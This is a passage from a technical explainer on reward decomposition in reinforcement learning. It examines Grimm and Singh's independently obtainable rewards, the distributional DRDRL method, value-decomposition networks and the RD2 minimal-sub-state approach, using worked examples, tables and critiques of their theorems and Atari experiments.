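The weights also change the ranking of splits in the two-goal example. With them, one goal per channel scores 10, equal halves score 4, and everything-and-zero scores at most 1.2. Without them, everything-and-zero could beat equal halves. Grimm and Singh report that the weights made collapses much rarer and were the most stable choice they tried. They used them in all their experiments.

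### What the theorems guarantee

Grimm and Singh prove two results about their objective. One says that well-separated sub-rewards lead to different behaviour. Suppose the observed reward is never negative and never exceeds $R_{\max}$. Suppose also that from state $s$ the sub-policy for part $i$ collects at least $C$ more of part $i$ than the sub-policy for part $j$ does. Then the two sub-policies must visit different states to some degree:

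$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,C}{2R_{\max}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two sub-policies' discounted state-visit distributions. It is 0 if one visits each state as often as the other does, and 1 if they have no states in common.

This guarantee is weak for the settings in the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $C = 1$, the distance must be at least 0.005. A tighter version of the proof only doubles the bound, to 0.01, because a sub-reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$ can gain only from states that its own sub-policy visits more often. Unless $C$ is close to its largest possible value, the theorem shows only that the sub-policies' state visits do not overlap completely. Grimm and Singh draw the stronger conclusion that independently obtainable rewards have sub-policies that occupy non-overlapping states.

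A split is saturated if it assigns the whole reward of each rewarding state to one channel. In their other theorem, Grimm and Singh prove that the best split under their objective is saturated if every term in the score has a weight of 1 and a further condition on the sub-policies holds.

The proof starts from an unsaturated split and holds its sub-policies fixed. Giving each state's whole reward to the channel whose sub-policy visits that state most then increases $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$, because no other division lets the channels collect more of that reward. Letting the sub-policies adapt to the new split can only increase $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ further.

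The spillover is harder to control. With equal weights, $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ and $J_{\text{independent}}$ add up to $V$, the total reward that all the sub-policies collect between them, whichever channel it belongs to. The score is therefore

$$J = 2J_{\text{nontrivial}} - V$$

If the adapted sub-policies collect much more reward in total, $V$ can rise by more than twice the gain in $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$. The saturated split then scores lower than the one it replaced. The further condition is that $V$ changes too little for this to happen.

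### Saturation and reward maps on Atari

Grimm and Singh then applied the method to three Atari games, *Pacman*, *Seaquest* and *Assault*, with 2, 3, 5 and 8 channels. To measure saturation, they took the largest share that any channel received of a reward and rescaled it:

$$P_{\text{sat}} = \frac{\max_i r_i/r - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

The result is 0 if all channels receive equal shares and 1 if one channel receives everything. The reported figure is the average over the rewards that a random policy collected.

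| Game | 2 channels | 3 channels | 5 channels | 8 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | .995 | .993 | .991 | .990 |
| *Pacman* | .989 | .979 | .955 | .947 |
| *Seaquest* | .986 | .974 | .940 | .989 |

Even the lowest score, .940, means that the leading channel received about 95% of each reward on average. Grimm and Singh take this as a sign that their theorem holds in practice. The scores are consistent with the theorem, but the runs used unequal weights, which it doesn't cover. A high score also doesn't show that a split is useful, because a split that gives one channel everything and the rest zero has a perfect saturation of 1.

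To see what the channels had learned, Grimm and Singh mapped where rewards arrived. They let a random policy play for 100,000 steps and divided the screen into squares of $10 \times 10$ pixels. For every reward, they recorded how the network split it and where a chosen object was at that moment. In *Seaquest* and *Pacman*, they tracked the object the player controls. In *Assault*, they tracked the player's laser and used only its horizontal position.

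Each channel mostly covered its own region of the screen. The separation was clearest with few channels but still visible with eight. Grimm and Singh conclude that location plays a significant role in the learned splits, but this doesn't settle whether a region also corresponds to a cause such as "diver".

### Comparison with controllable factors

An earlier method also trained policies for separate aspects of the environment, but without using the reward. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) describes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called features, and reconstructs the image from them. Each feature $f_k$ has a policy that should change this feature and leave the others alone. A measure called selectivity expresses how well it does so in a step from $s$ to $s'$:

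$$\text{sel}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f_k(s') - f_k(s)|}{\sum_{j}|f_{j}(s') - f_{j}(s)|}\right]$$

If a step changes one feature by 0.8 and another by 0.2, the selectivity of the first is 0.8. In a directed variant, the numerator has no absolute value, so the policy has to increase its feature. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) present the same hypothesis in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* and stress that the method needs no external reward.

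Grimm and Singh ran the directed variant on the grid with four rewarding corners. It produced four policies, each of which repeated one move (up, down, left or right) in every state, while the four sub-policies from their own method headed for the four corners. This difference reflects the methods' aims more than their quality. On a similar grid in *Independently Controllable Factors*, the features recovered the horizontal and vertical position of a moving square, with a policy for each direction, as intended.

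Grimm and Singh compared the average game reward that each method's policies collected on the Atari games, allowing the controllable-factors method two policies for each of their own. With two channels, their method averaged 178 against 27 in *Assault*, 58 against 4 in *Seaquest* and 194 against 110 in *Pacman*. It averaged more in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and channel number. The exception was *Pacman* with eight channels, where it averaged 65 and the controllable-factors method averaged 72.

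A method that trains on the reward should collect more of it than one that ignores it, so these results are weak evidence of which method splits the reward better. The averages also fell steadily as the number of channels grew, from 194 to 65 in *Pacman*, as one would expect when each sub-policy pursues a smaller share of the rewards. The equation $J = 2J_{\text{nontrivial}} - V$ even penalizes a split for total reward that isn't the sub-policy's own.

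Grimm and Singh also measured how much a policy's choice of action varies from state to state. Their sub-policies scored between 0.10 and 0.28, while the controllable-factors policies scored at most 0.012. They found the near-zero values surprising, but a policy can have high selectivity while choosing the same action in every state, because selectivity measures only the effect of one step, and moving up changes the vertical position from almost anywhere.

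Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, trained policies to control separate features before the agent saw any reward. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, learned controllable variables from images by comparing what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. They reported better results than earlier methods on three small domains. On the hardest, a room with a key and a locked door, the learned variables scored an average of 0.57, where 1 means that every variable fully predicts its true counterpart.

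Methods that look only for controllable variables can support reward decomposition but not replace it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that some relevant variables are outside the agent's control. In Monster-Treasure, one of the two sub-rewards depends on the monster's position, but the monster moves by itself, so these methods have no reason to isolate that position.

### Resets, short rollouts and the best of four runs

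The method needs resets, which limits where it can run. Lin and colleagues objected in 2019 that it cannot apply to general settings in which an agent can hardly revisit a state, so they did not use it as a baseline. Resets are possible in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but usually not for a robot in a kitchen.

Resets also add many steps to training. Grimm and Singh use batches of 32 in all their training. If each sub-policy plays one 10-step rollout from each of 32 states, an update takes 640 extra steps with two channels and 2,560 with eight. An update follows every 20 steps of ordinary play, so the rollouts use at least 32 times as many steps as ordinary play with two channels and 128 times as many with eight. Comparisons that leave out these steps overstate how fast the method learns.

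The rollouts stop after 10 steps, which affects what counts as independent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its value. But if two sources of reward are too far apart for one rollout to reach both, they produce no measured spillover, even if each sub-policy would later collect both. This favours splits by distance and may help explain why the channels on Atari followed screen location.

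In each experiment that learned a split, Grimm and Singh trained four times and kept the highest-scoring split. Anyone could do the same, because computing the score doesn't require knowing the true causes. But the published results describe the best of four attempts, and their reliability depends on how often a single run succeeds. If only 30% of runs gave a good split, a batch of four would still contain at least one with probability $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. The learning curves for new agents that use the sub-policies as actions average over four random seeds, but all four seeds use the same selected split, so the curves don't show how much the splits vary.

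### Separate pursuit and separate causes

Even with perfect training, the split that scores best on this criterion can fail to match the causes of the reward. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor, with a coin in the middle and a gem at the far end, each worth 1, and can't reach the gem without picking up the coin. Splitting the reward by object gives own sub-values of 1 and 1, but the gem sub-policy also collects the coin. If the coin sub-policy stops after the coin, the score is $2 - 1 = 1$. Putting both objects in one channel gives an own sub-value of 2, and the score is 2 minus whatever reward the empty channel's sub-policy collects by accident. If that accidental reward averages less than 1, the plain score is higher for this split, even though it doesn't separate the coin from the gem.

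The order is reversed with the weights Grimm and Singh used in their experiments, where splitting by object scores 9 and the combined channel scores less than 0.4. Which split scores higher depends on how the designer weighs independence against empty channels, and the reward does not determine that weighting.

A single cause can also be split across several channels. Even if the rewards in the four-corner grid are all of the same kind, each corner gets its own channel when there are four, because the agent can visit the corners separately.

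Another weakness is that the measured spillover can depend on how the Q-network happens to break ties. In the corridor, the coin sub-policy can stop after taking the coin or walk on to the gem, and it earns the same sub-reward either way.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, avoid such ties. A designer supplies the features, each of which is either zero or a fixed positive value. They train one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others, so the agent avoids the other items instead of ignoring them. Their definition of independence is also stricter. From every starting state, there must be a route that visits every state where one feature is positive and none where another is, which is not true of the gem in the corridor.

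If such policies exist, one per feature is enough to obtain the highest possible total reward for any weighted sum of the features. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies. The proof requires an environment without randomness, since a chance event could make an agent pick up the wrong item. Grimm and Singh penalise spillover but don't forbid it, so they can train in random environments, but without this guarantee.

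### Rewards that cancel and rewards that punish

The softmax cannot produce some correct splits. For the double event in Monster-Treasure, the correct components are +2 and −2, but the softmax gives each component a share of the total reward, which is 0, so both components come out as 0.

Softmax shares also fail when parts of opposite sign don't cancel exactly. The shares are all between 0 and 1, so every part has the same sign as the total. If finding the treasure gives +2 and touching the monster gives −5, the double event yields −3, and the correct split would need shares of −⅔ and 1⅔. Softmax shares instead give the treasure channel a negative reward when the agent finds the treasure. A network that predicts each part separately and adds up the predictions can produce parts with opposite signs. In *RD2*, Lin and colleagues trained such a network on the Monster-Treasure total, and it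 predicted 1.92 and −1.84 for a double event.

Simultaneous rewards of the same sign create a different problem. If two causes each contribute a reward of 1 in the same step, the correct shares are ½ and ½. A softmax can represent these shares, but the objective favours giving the whole reward of 2 to one channel, and the correct split would get a saturation score of 0.

Penalties also distort the score. The own sub-value of a channel that contains only the monster penalty can never exceed 0, because the best its sub-policy can do is avoid the monster. The channel therefore looks as empty as a trivial one. If the treasure sub-policy touches the monster once every ten episodes, the spillover is $-2/10 = -0.2$ per episode. Subtracting this spillover raises the score by 0.2, so the split looks more independent the more often the treasure sub-policy touches the monster.

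The Atari experiments could not reveal any of these problems, because Grimm and Singh clipped all rewards to between 0 and 1. This removed every penalty and made all scoring steps worth the same, however many points they gave in the game.

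## Can a split be found inside the prediction of future returns?

Grimm and Singh's method needs resets because it plays out each sub-policy to measure the reward it collects. But a Q-learning agent already predicts the future reward of every action it considers, and splitting that prediction takes no extra play. Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning (DRDRL), introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2019, builds this split into the agent's network and learns from ordinary play using only the total reward. Each channel of the network predicts a share of the future return, and the sub-rewards must then be derived from these predictions.

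### Predicting a distribution of returns

An action value is an average, so it doesn't show how much returns vary. An action that always yields 1 has the same value as one that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Distributional reinforcement learning instead predicts the probability of each possible return. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes C51, an early algorithm of this kind, which uses a set of evenly spaced returns, called atoms, over a fixed range. For every action, the network outputs one probability per atom. Rainbow, the Atari agent on which Lin and colleagues built DRDRL, has 51 atoms from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart.

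As in ordinary Q-learning, the training target combines the reward just received with the discounted prediction for the next state. Suppose the atoms are 0, 1 and 2, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the predicted probabilities for the next state are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the three possible returns become 1, 1.9 and 2.8. The algorithm assigns the probability of 2.8 to the highest atom, 2. It splits the probability of 1.9 between the two nearest atoms according to closeness, with a tenth going to 1 and nine tenths to 2. The target is then (0, 0.15, 0.85). Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p$ is the target and $q$ is the prediction for the current state and action.

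### Adding channels by convolution

In DRDRL, channel $i$ outputs a distribution $\mathcal{F}_i$ for its own sub-return $Z_i$, the discounted sum of its sub-reward. To train on the total reward, the network needs the distribution of the sum $Z = Z_1 + \dots + Z_n$. If the sub-returns are independent, this is the convolution of the channels' distributions. For two channels,

$$P(Z = v) = \sum_k P(Z_1 = a_k)\,P(Z_2 = v - a_k)$$

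Suppose one channel has probabilities (0.5, 0.5) on the values 0 and 1, and another has (0.2, 0.8). Their total is 0 with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and 2 with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. It is 1 if one channel yields 1 and the other 0, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The total's distribution is therefore (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) on the values 0, 1 and 2.

Lin and colleagues divide Rainbow's range and atoms among the channels, so that the network stays about the same size. With two channels, each has 25 atoms between −5 and 5. With three, each has 17 atoms between −3.33 and 3.33. In both cases the convolution has 49 atoms between −10 and 10.

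A distribution constrains the parts more than an average does. The average total in the example is 1.3, which could be 0.5 + 0.8, 0.65 + 0.65 or any other pair with that sum. But if each channel has only the atoms 0 and 1, and the two channels yield 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, matching the distribution requires $pq = 0.4$ and $(1-p)(1-q) = 0.1$. The only solution is 0.5 and 0.8, in either order. Two equal channels at 0.65 would give totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of about 0.12, 0.46 and 0.42, so the prediction loss can rule out this kind of equal split.

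This helps less when the returns have a less distinctive shape. A total that is always 3 could be 1 + 2, 1.5 + 1.5 or 3 + 0. The sum of two independent, normally distributed returns is also normally distributed, so a normally distributed total fits any division of its mean and variance between two channels. The total also doesn't reveal which component belongs to which channel, because convolution gives the same result in either order.

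### Sources that are not independent

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sub-returns usually depend on each other, but treat them as independent as an approximation. Suppose two sources each yield 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The table gives the probabilities of totals of 0, 1 and 2.

| How the sources are related | True distribution of the total | Convolution of the true parts |
|---|---|---|
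| Independent | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |
| Both pay or neither does | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |
| Exactly one pays | (0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |

The mean is 1 everywhere in the table, so convolving the true parts would not mislead an agent that picks the action with the highest mean.

The split can still go wrong, because training fits the whole distribution and not just its mean. When exactly one source gives a reward, a channel that always yields 1 and another that always yields 0 match the total with a cross-entropy of 0. The true parts have a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the prediction loss is lower for a trivial decomposition than for the correct one. The same can happen when both sources give rewards together, if the grid lets one channel represent a return of 2. That channel can then represent the whole distribution while the other stays at 0.

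In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built one maze where collecting the reward on one side cuts the agent off from the reward on the other, and another where the agent gets both rewards or neither. They trained a network to predict all the returns jointly from images alone, and its samples closely matched the true combinations in both mazes. But Zhang and colleagues supplied the component rewards, and an agent that receives only the total reward never observes which combinations occur.

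Lin and colleagues also tried a version of DRDRL with three channels and no independence assumption. The first channel has 4 probabilities, the second has 16 (4 for each value of the first), and the third has 64. This version performed much worse than the convolution, and they attribute this to the number of samples available for learning. The coarser grid may also have contributed, because with 4 equally spaced atoms per channel the total can take only 10 different values, compared with 49 for the convolution. The test changed both the resolution and the independence assumption, so it can't show that assuming independence is harmless.

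### The term that pushes channels apart

To discourage trivial splits, Lin and colleagues add a second term to the loss. For two channels $i$ and $j$, it is

$$J_{ij} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{F}(x, a_i^*)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{F}(x, a_j^*)\big), \qquad a_i^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[Z_i(x,a)]$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the action with the highest expected sub-return in channel $i$, and $\mathcal{F}(x,a)$ is the predicted distribution of the total return. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The full loss is the prediction loss minus $\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}$, with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so minimising it encourages a large divergence. The idea is that channels for different sources should have different best actions, and that these actions should lead to different distributions of the total return.

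The term sometimes ranks splits in the wrong order. Suppose a submarine can go up to rescue a diver, dive to shoot a shark, or wait. Going up yields a return of 1 from the diver with probability 0.9, and diving yields 1 from the shark with the same probability. Waiting yields 1 from the shark with probability 0.1. All other returns are 0.

| Split | Best action for channel 1 | Best action for channel 2 | $J_{12}$ |
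|---|---|---|---|
| Diver and shark | Up | Dive | 0 |
| Equal halves | Up or dive | Same as channel 1 | 0 |
| Everything and zero | Up or dive | All tie | 0, or 1.76 if the tie falls on waiting |

The intended split scores 0 because going up and diving have the same distribution of total returns. The empty channel scores higher if its tie between actions is broken in favor of a bad one. If diving succeeded with probability only 0.3, the intended split would score 0.79, so the term rewards the intended split when the sources differ in value.

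These figures use the full divergence. Lin and colleagues compute only its cross-entropy part, which gives 0.33 and 2.08 instead of 0 and 1.76. The order is the same, but when two channels favour the same action, using only the cross-entropy rewards the network for making the total return less certain.

A small change in the network's weights usually leaves each channel's best action the same, so the term's gradient doesn't pass through the choice of action, and training on the term can change the best actions only as a side effect. The gradient passes only through the predicted totals for the two chosen actions. From there it reaches both channels through the convolution, but it depends on their sum and doesn't determine which channel should account for which source.

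A NeurIPS reviewer asked Lin and colleagues whether a term with such a small weight was needed. The appendix of the published paper compares training with and without it, and the agents' learning curves differ noticeably. The term therefore affects learning, but the change in game scores doesn't show whether it made the channels match the sources better.

### What else narrows the choice

The prediction loss and the separating term allow many splits. Since convolution is symmetric, channel 1 could predict the diver return in one state and the shark return in another, with channel 2 predicting the remaining return each time, and the total would be correct in both states. The total also stays the same if one channel's distribution shifts up by two atoms and the other's shifts down by two. The size of the shift can differ between actions, as long as no probability leaves the grid, so shifting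 can change which action is best for a channel.

Lin and colleagues first tried to distinguish the channels by giving each a separate portion of the network's features, but found that this was not enough. They then gave each channel an identity code, called a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the channel's own place and 0 elsewhere. A small layer $\phi$ turns the code $e_i$ into a list of weights, which multiply the features $\psi(x)$ one by one:

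$$\mathcal{F}_i(x,a) = \mathcal{F}_{\theta_i}\big(\psi(x) \odot \phi(e_i)\big)_a$$

If the features are (4, 1, 3), a channel with weights (1, 0, 0.5) receives (4, 0, 1.5), and a channel with weights (0, 1, 0.5) receives (0, 1, 1.5). A channel's weights are the same in every state, which makes it easier for the channel to keep one role throughout the game. But the loss doesn't require the weights to be small or to differ between channels, so if a feature encodes the whole score, both channels can use it.

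The limited range restricts the split more firmly. With two channels, neither can represent a return above 5, so if the total return is 8, each must contribute at least 3. One channel can contribute the whole return and the other zero only in states where the total is 5 or less. An equal split is within the range in every state.

The limit can also rule out correct splits. If the submarine can expect a return of 7 from sharks and 1 from divers, the shark channel stops at 5 and the other channel has to cover the remaining 2 from sharks. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that even C51, which doesn't split the return, often needs a new range for tasks with rewards of a different size. DRDRL gives every channel the same range, although reward sources within one game may differ in size just as much.

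When several splits remain possible, the network's starting weights and the order of its experience can determine which one it learns. Lin and colleagues averaged their learning curves over three random seeds, but in their analysis of *Seaquest* they don't report how often different seeds led to the same split.

### Working back from returns to rewards

A sub-return consists of the sub-reward now and the discounted sub-return from the next state onwards. Lin and colleagues therefore recover the sub-reward by subtraction:

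$$R_i = Z_i - \gamma Z_i'$$

Here $Z_i'$ is the sub-return for the next state and action. Taking expectations gives each channel one number per step. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and, over one step, the expected sub-return falls from 3.0 to 2.2 in channel 1 and rises from 2.0 to 2.1 in channel 2. The sub-rewards are $3.0 - 0.9 \times 2.2 = 1.02$ and $2.0 - 0.9 \times 2.1 = 0.11$, which add up to 1.13. If the game's reward was 1, the extra 0.13 is prediction error.

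Chance can produce a sub-reward when the game gives no reward. Suppose an action pays nothing and leads with equal probability to a state where channel 1's expected sub-return is 2 or one where it is 0. The correct expectation before the step is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The subtraction then gives $0.9 - 1.8 = -0.9$ after a lucky outcome and +0.9 after an unlucky one. These errors average out over many steps, but they appear as spikes with the wrong sign in a plot of a single game. Another reviewer suggested that Lin and colleagues examine moments when a sub-reward spikes and the game's reward does not. Amounts that move between the channels can also cause such spikes, and these cancel in the sum.

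The reviewer who questioned the separating term also doubted the derivation of this formula, because the equation for the best policy contains a maximum and may not be linear. This causes no difficulty for the total, because all the channels refer to the same global action and their sub-returns therefore add up. But it gives an equation only for the total, not for each channel. The subtraction yields sub-rewards consistent with whatever the channels predict, so getting sub-rewards from it is no evidence that the channels match the real sources. Lin and colleagues call the sub-rewards arbitrary and use the formula only to visualise the split.

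### Sharks and divers in *Seaquest*

The main evidence that DRDRL can find a meaningful split comes from a test on *Seaquest* with two channels. Along a recorded game, the recovered sub-rewards roughly added up to the observed reward. Channel 1 supplied most of the reward when the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling its oxygen, and channel 2 supplied most of it when the submarine shot sharks. The predicted sub-returns followed the same pattern, with channel 1 higher at the surface and channel 2 higher in deep water.

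Lin and colleagues then tallied each channel's best action at every step of one game. Channel 1's was most often to go up, and channel 2's was most often to go down while firing. They also let each channel control the submarine alone, which they had never done in training. The submarine tended to stay near the surface under channel 1, while under channel 2 it hunted sharks aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. Saliency maps, which show the parts of the image that affect a channel most, highlighted the oxygen for one channel and the sharks for the other.

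All these observations fit a split into sharks and divers, but they also fit a split by depth. Rescues happen at the surface and most shooting happens below it, so a reward's cause is closely tied to the depth where it is earned. One could test which split was learned by placing a shark just below the surface and seeing which channel responds when the submarine shoots it.

Oxygen also makes the result harder to interpret, because it keeps the submarine alive to collect rewards from both sharks and divers. A correct shark channel should therefore assign value to a refill too. The submarine suffocated under channel 2, which may mean that channel 1 had absorbed the value of survival.

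The submarine's death has another possible explanation. The predictions are for an agent that takes one action and then follows the global action, which includes going up for oxygen in time. Shooting one more shark can therefore look better at every step than surfacing now, and a submarine controlled by channel 2 alone then keeps postponing the refill. Its death shows that choosing a channel's best action at each step need not produce the best policy for its sub-reward, but it doesn't prove that the split is wrong.

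### Splitting a team's reward between its players

A similar sum works better when the channels have different inputs. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained teams of two players that received only a shared reward. Each player $i$ has a value $\tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$ that depends on its own observations so far, $h^i$, and its own action, $a^i$. The network learns by fitting the sum to the team's return:

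$$Q \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h^1,a^1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h^2,a^2)$$

In the game Fetch, players carry objects across a small grid. The team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, with no indication of who earned them. Each player sees only four squares ahead and two to either side. After training, a player's value generally rose before that player's own pick-ups and deliveries and fell afterwards. In one example, the second player's value spiked just before it delivered an object.

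The separate observations explain much of this. If player 1 cannot see player 2, its observations contain little that helps predict player 2's next delivery. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), which adapts the approach to a single agent, describes it as crediting each player according to how well its own state and action predict the team's return. In DRDRL, both channels see the whole screen and evaluate the same actions, so either can predict the reward from any source.

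The players' values are not completely determined either. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the best additive fit and finds that the only undetermined terms cancel in the sum and don't affect any player's choice of action. The amounts that can move between DRDRL's channels have no such guarantee. Even with that guarantee, a player's value is technically a utility, an arbitrary term in a sum, because training never fits it to an expected return of its own, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out.

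Sunehag and colleagues also used one-hot identity codes, so that players sharing one network could take on different roles. Their players' inputs already differed without the code, whereas in DRDRL the code is the main difference between the channels' inputs. The team method also separates the reward only by player, so a player's pick-ups and deliveries stay mixed in a single value.

### Sub-rewards tied to the agent's own play

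In *RD2*, a year after DRDRL, Lin and colleagues objected that their earlier method yields sub-rewards only for transitions from the agent's own policy, so it can't split the reward for an arbitrary state and action. This makes the sub-rewards hard to use for other purposes, such as training a new agent.

This is because the subtraction $Z_i - \gamma Z_i'$ needs both the current state and the next one, and accurate predictions of what the agent will collect from each. A program can apply the formula to any recorded step, but the predictions are unreliable in situations the agent has rarely met. An agent trained only on the shark component would stay under water longer than the agent that learned the split, and would soon reach such situations.

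The predictions also depend on the policy. If the agent learns a safer route to the surface, its expected sub-returns change even though the game's rewards do not. The subtraction would remove this dependence if the predictions were perfect and the split of the reward were fixed, because both terms would change together. But DRDRL fits only the total return, so further training can change the split while the game stays the same. The network in *RD2* instead predicts each sub-reward directly from the current state and action.

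## Can a split be found by giving each part as few features as possible?

RD2, short for Reward Decomposition with Representation Disentanglement, learns a separate function for each sub-reward. It can therefore split the reward for any state and action, including those the agent has learned to avoid. Among the possible splits, Lin and colleagues prefer those in which each function needs as few features as possible. In a good split of the Monster-Treasure reward, for example, the function for the monster's sub-reward does not need the treasure's coordinates.

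### The smallest sub-state that is enough

To make "few features" precise, Lin and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A coordinate that takes five values equally often has an entropy of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, and one that never changes has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$.

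For a given sub-reward $r_i$, a sub-state is sufficient if it predicts $r_i$ as well as any selection of variables can. The sufficient sub-states form the set

$$M_i = \Big\{\hat s \subseteq s \;:\; H(r_i \mid \hat s, a) = \min_{\bar s \subseteq s} H(r_i \mid \bar s, a)\Big\}$$

The minimal sufficient supporting sub-state $s_i$ is the member of $M_i$ with the lowest entropy:

$$H(s_i) = \min_{\hat s \in M_i} H(\hat s)$$

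On a $5 \times 5$ grid where all positions are equally likely and only positions matter, the treasure's coordinates alone leave 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the treasure reward, because the agent is on the treasure's square one time in 25. Adding the agent's coordinates reduces this to 0. Adding the monster's as well doesn't improve the prediction but raises the entropy of the sub-state, so the minimal sub-state contains only the agent's and the treasure's coordinates. In other games, some uncertainty remains even if the sub-state includes every variable, because the reward is partly random.

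The next definition compares whole splits. A set of $K$ sub-rewards is a K-minimal supporting reward decomposition if its sub-states have the lowest total entropy,

$$\sum_{i=1}^K H(s_i) = \min_{(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K) \in C}\; \sum_{i=1}^K H(\hat s_i)$$

where $C$ contains the splits that add up to $r$ and in which no channel's sub-state is a subset of another's:

$$C = \Big\{(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K) \;:\; \sum_i \hat r_i = r,\;\; \hat s_i \not\subseteq \hat s_j \text{ for all } i \neq j\Big\}$$

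### Counting features in Monster-Treasure

If the six coordinates vary independently and equally, the entropy of a sub-state is proportional to the number of coordinates in it, so we can compare splits by counting the coordinates in each sub-state.

| Split | Channel 1 needs | Channel 2 needs | Units | Does one sub-state contain the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | agent, monster | agent, treasure | 4 + 4 = 8 | No |
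| Equal halves | everything | everything | 6 + 6 = 12 | Yes |
| Everything and zero | everything | nothing | 6 + 0 = 6 | Yes |
| A function of the agent's position added and subtracted | everything | agent | 6 + 2 = 8 | Yes |
| Half of one cause in the wrong channel | everything | agent, treasure | 6 + 4 = 10 | Yes |

Compactness alone would favor the split that puts the whole reward in one part and zero in the other, because it totals only 6 units. It also can't distinguish the intended split from the one that adds a function to one part and subtracts it from the other, since both total 8. The rule against containment excludes all four unwanted splits.

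Compactness is still necessary, because some bad splits satisfy the rule. Suppose the treasure channel also contains a function of the agent's position and the monster's horizontal coordinate, and the monster channel subtracts the same function. The treasure channel then needs five coordinates and the monster channel four. Neither set contains the other, so only the total of 9 coordinates excludes this split.

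The two channels in any permitted split have at least 8 coordinates in total, counting shared coordinates twice. The treasure reward and the monster penalty each depend jointly on four coordinates, so for each of them some channel must have all four. A single channel with all six coordinates could cover both, but that split isn't permitted because the channel would contain every coordinate the other one used.

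The definition therefore finds the right sub-states here, but it doesn't determine the sub-rewards. As with any shared variable, a function of the agent's position can be moved from the monster part to the treasure part, and the count stays at 4 + 4. The function can also depend on the action, because the definition takes the action as known and doesn't count it. For example, the treasure part could give 3 for moving left from a certain square while the monster part gives −3 for the same move.

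The containment rule can also exclude a correct split. Suppose the game has, instead of the monster, a swamp that penalises the agent on certain squares. The swamp penalty depends only on the agent's coordinates, which the treasure channel also uses, so the rule excludes the intended split. It also excludes every other split of this reward, because the treasure channel must use all four coordinates in the game. Real tasks have sub-rewards like this. In Lunar Lander, the penalty for using the engines depends only on the action, so its sub-state is empty and every other sub-state contains it.

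### Why sub-states have to overlap

Lin and colleagues don't use the simpler rule of giving each variable to exactly one channel, because the agent's position matters for both the treasure and the monster. If only the treasure channel received the agent's coordinates, the monster channel's input would include the monster's position but not whether the agent was there too. Its prediction with the lowest squared error would then be the average penalty, $-2/25 = -0.08$, at every step. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also describes this overlap as inevitable, although its training objective encourages independent sub-states where possible.

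Whether two causes share a variable depends partly on how the state is represented. Suppose the six numbers are the treasure's position relative to the agent, the monster's position relative to the agent, and the agent's own position. The treasure reward then needs only the treasure's relative position, and the monster penalty only the monster's, so the intended split uses 2 + 2 features and shares none. Adding a function of the agent's position to one part and subtracting it from the other would bring the agent's coordinates into both, raising the count to 4 + 4, so compactness would rule it out. The parts could still differ from the intended ones by a constant for each action, because the definition doesn't count the action. But a designer who chooses relative coordinates for this purpose has already supplied part of the answer.

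### From variables to masks

On Atari there is no list of variables to choose from, so RD2 first passes the image through a convolutional network, which produces a feature map $f(s)$. This is a grid of $11 \times 11$ image regions with 64 features for each, or 7,744 numbers. Each channel has a mask $m_i(s)$ of the same size, with values between 0 and 1, and its sub-state is the product

$$\hat s_i = f(s) \odot m_i(s)$$

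Another network $g_i$ predicts the sub-reward from $\hat s_i$ and the action. The mask has to depend on the state because each feature corresponds to a fixed region of the image, while objects move. A channel for the monster therefore needs the features of whichever region the monster is in.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss makes the channels add up to the observed reward:

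$$L_{\text{sum}} = \Big(r - \sum_{i=1}^K g_i(\hat s_i, a)\Big)^2$$

The compactness loss should be $\sum_i H(\hat s_i)$, but estimating the entropy of thousands of features during training is slow. Lin and colleagues replace it with a measure of mask size. Multiplying a continuous random quantity by a constant $c$ changes its entropy by $\log |c|$. They apply this to each feature and then take an upper bound, which avoids logarithms of very small mask values:

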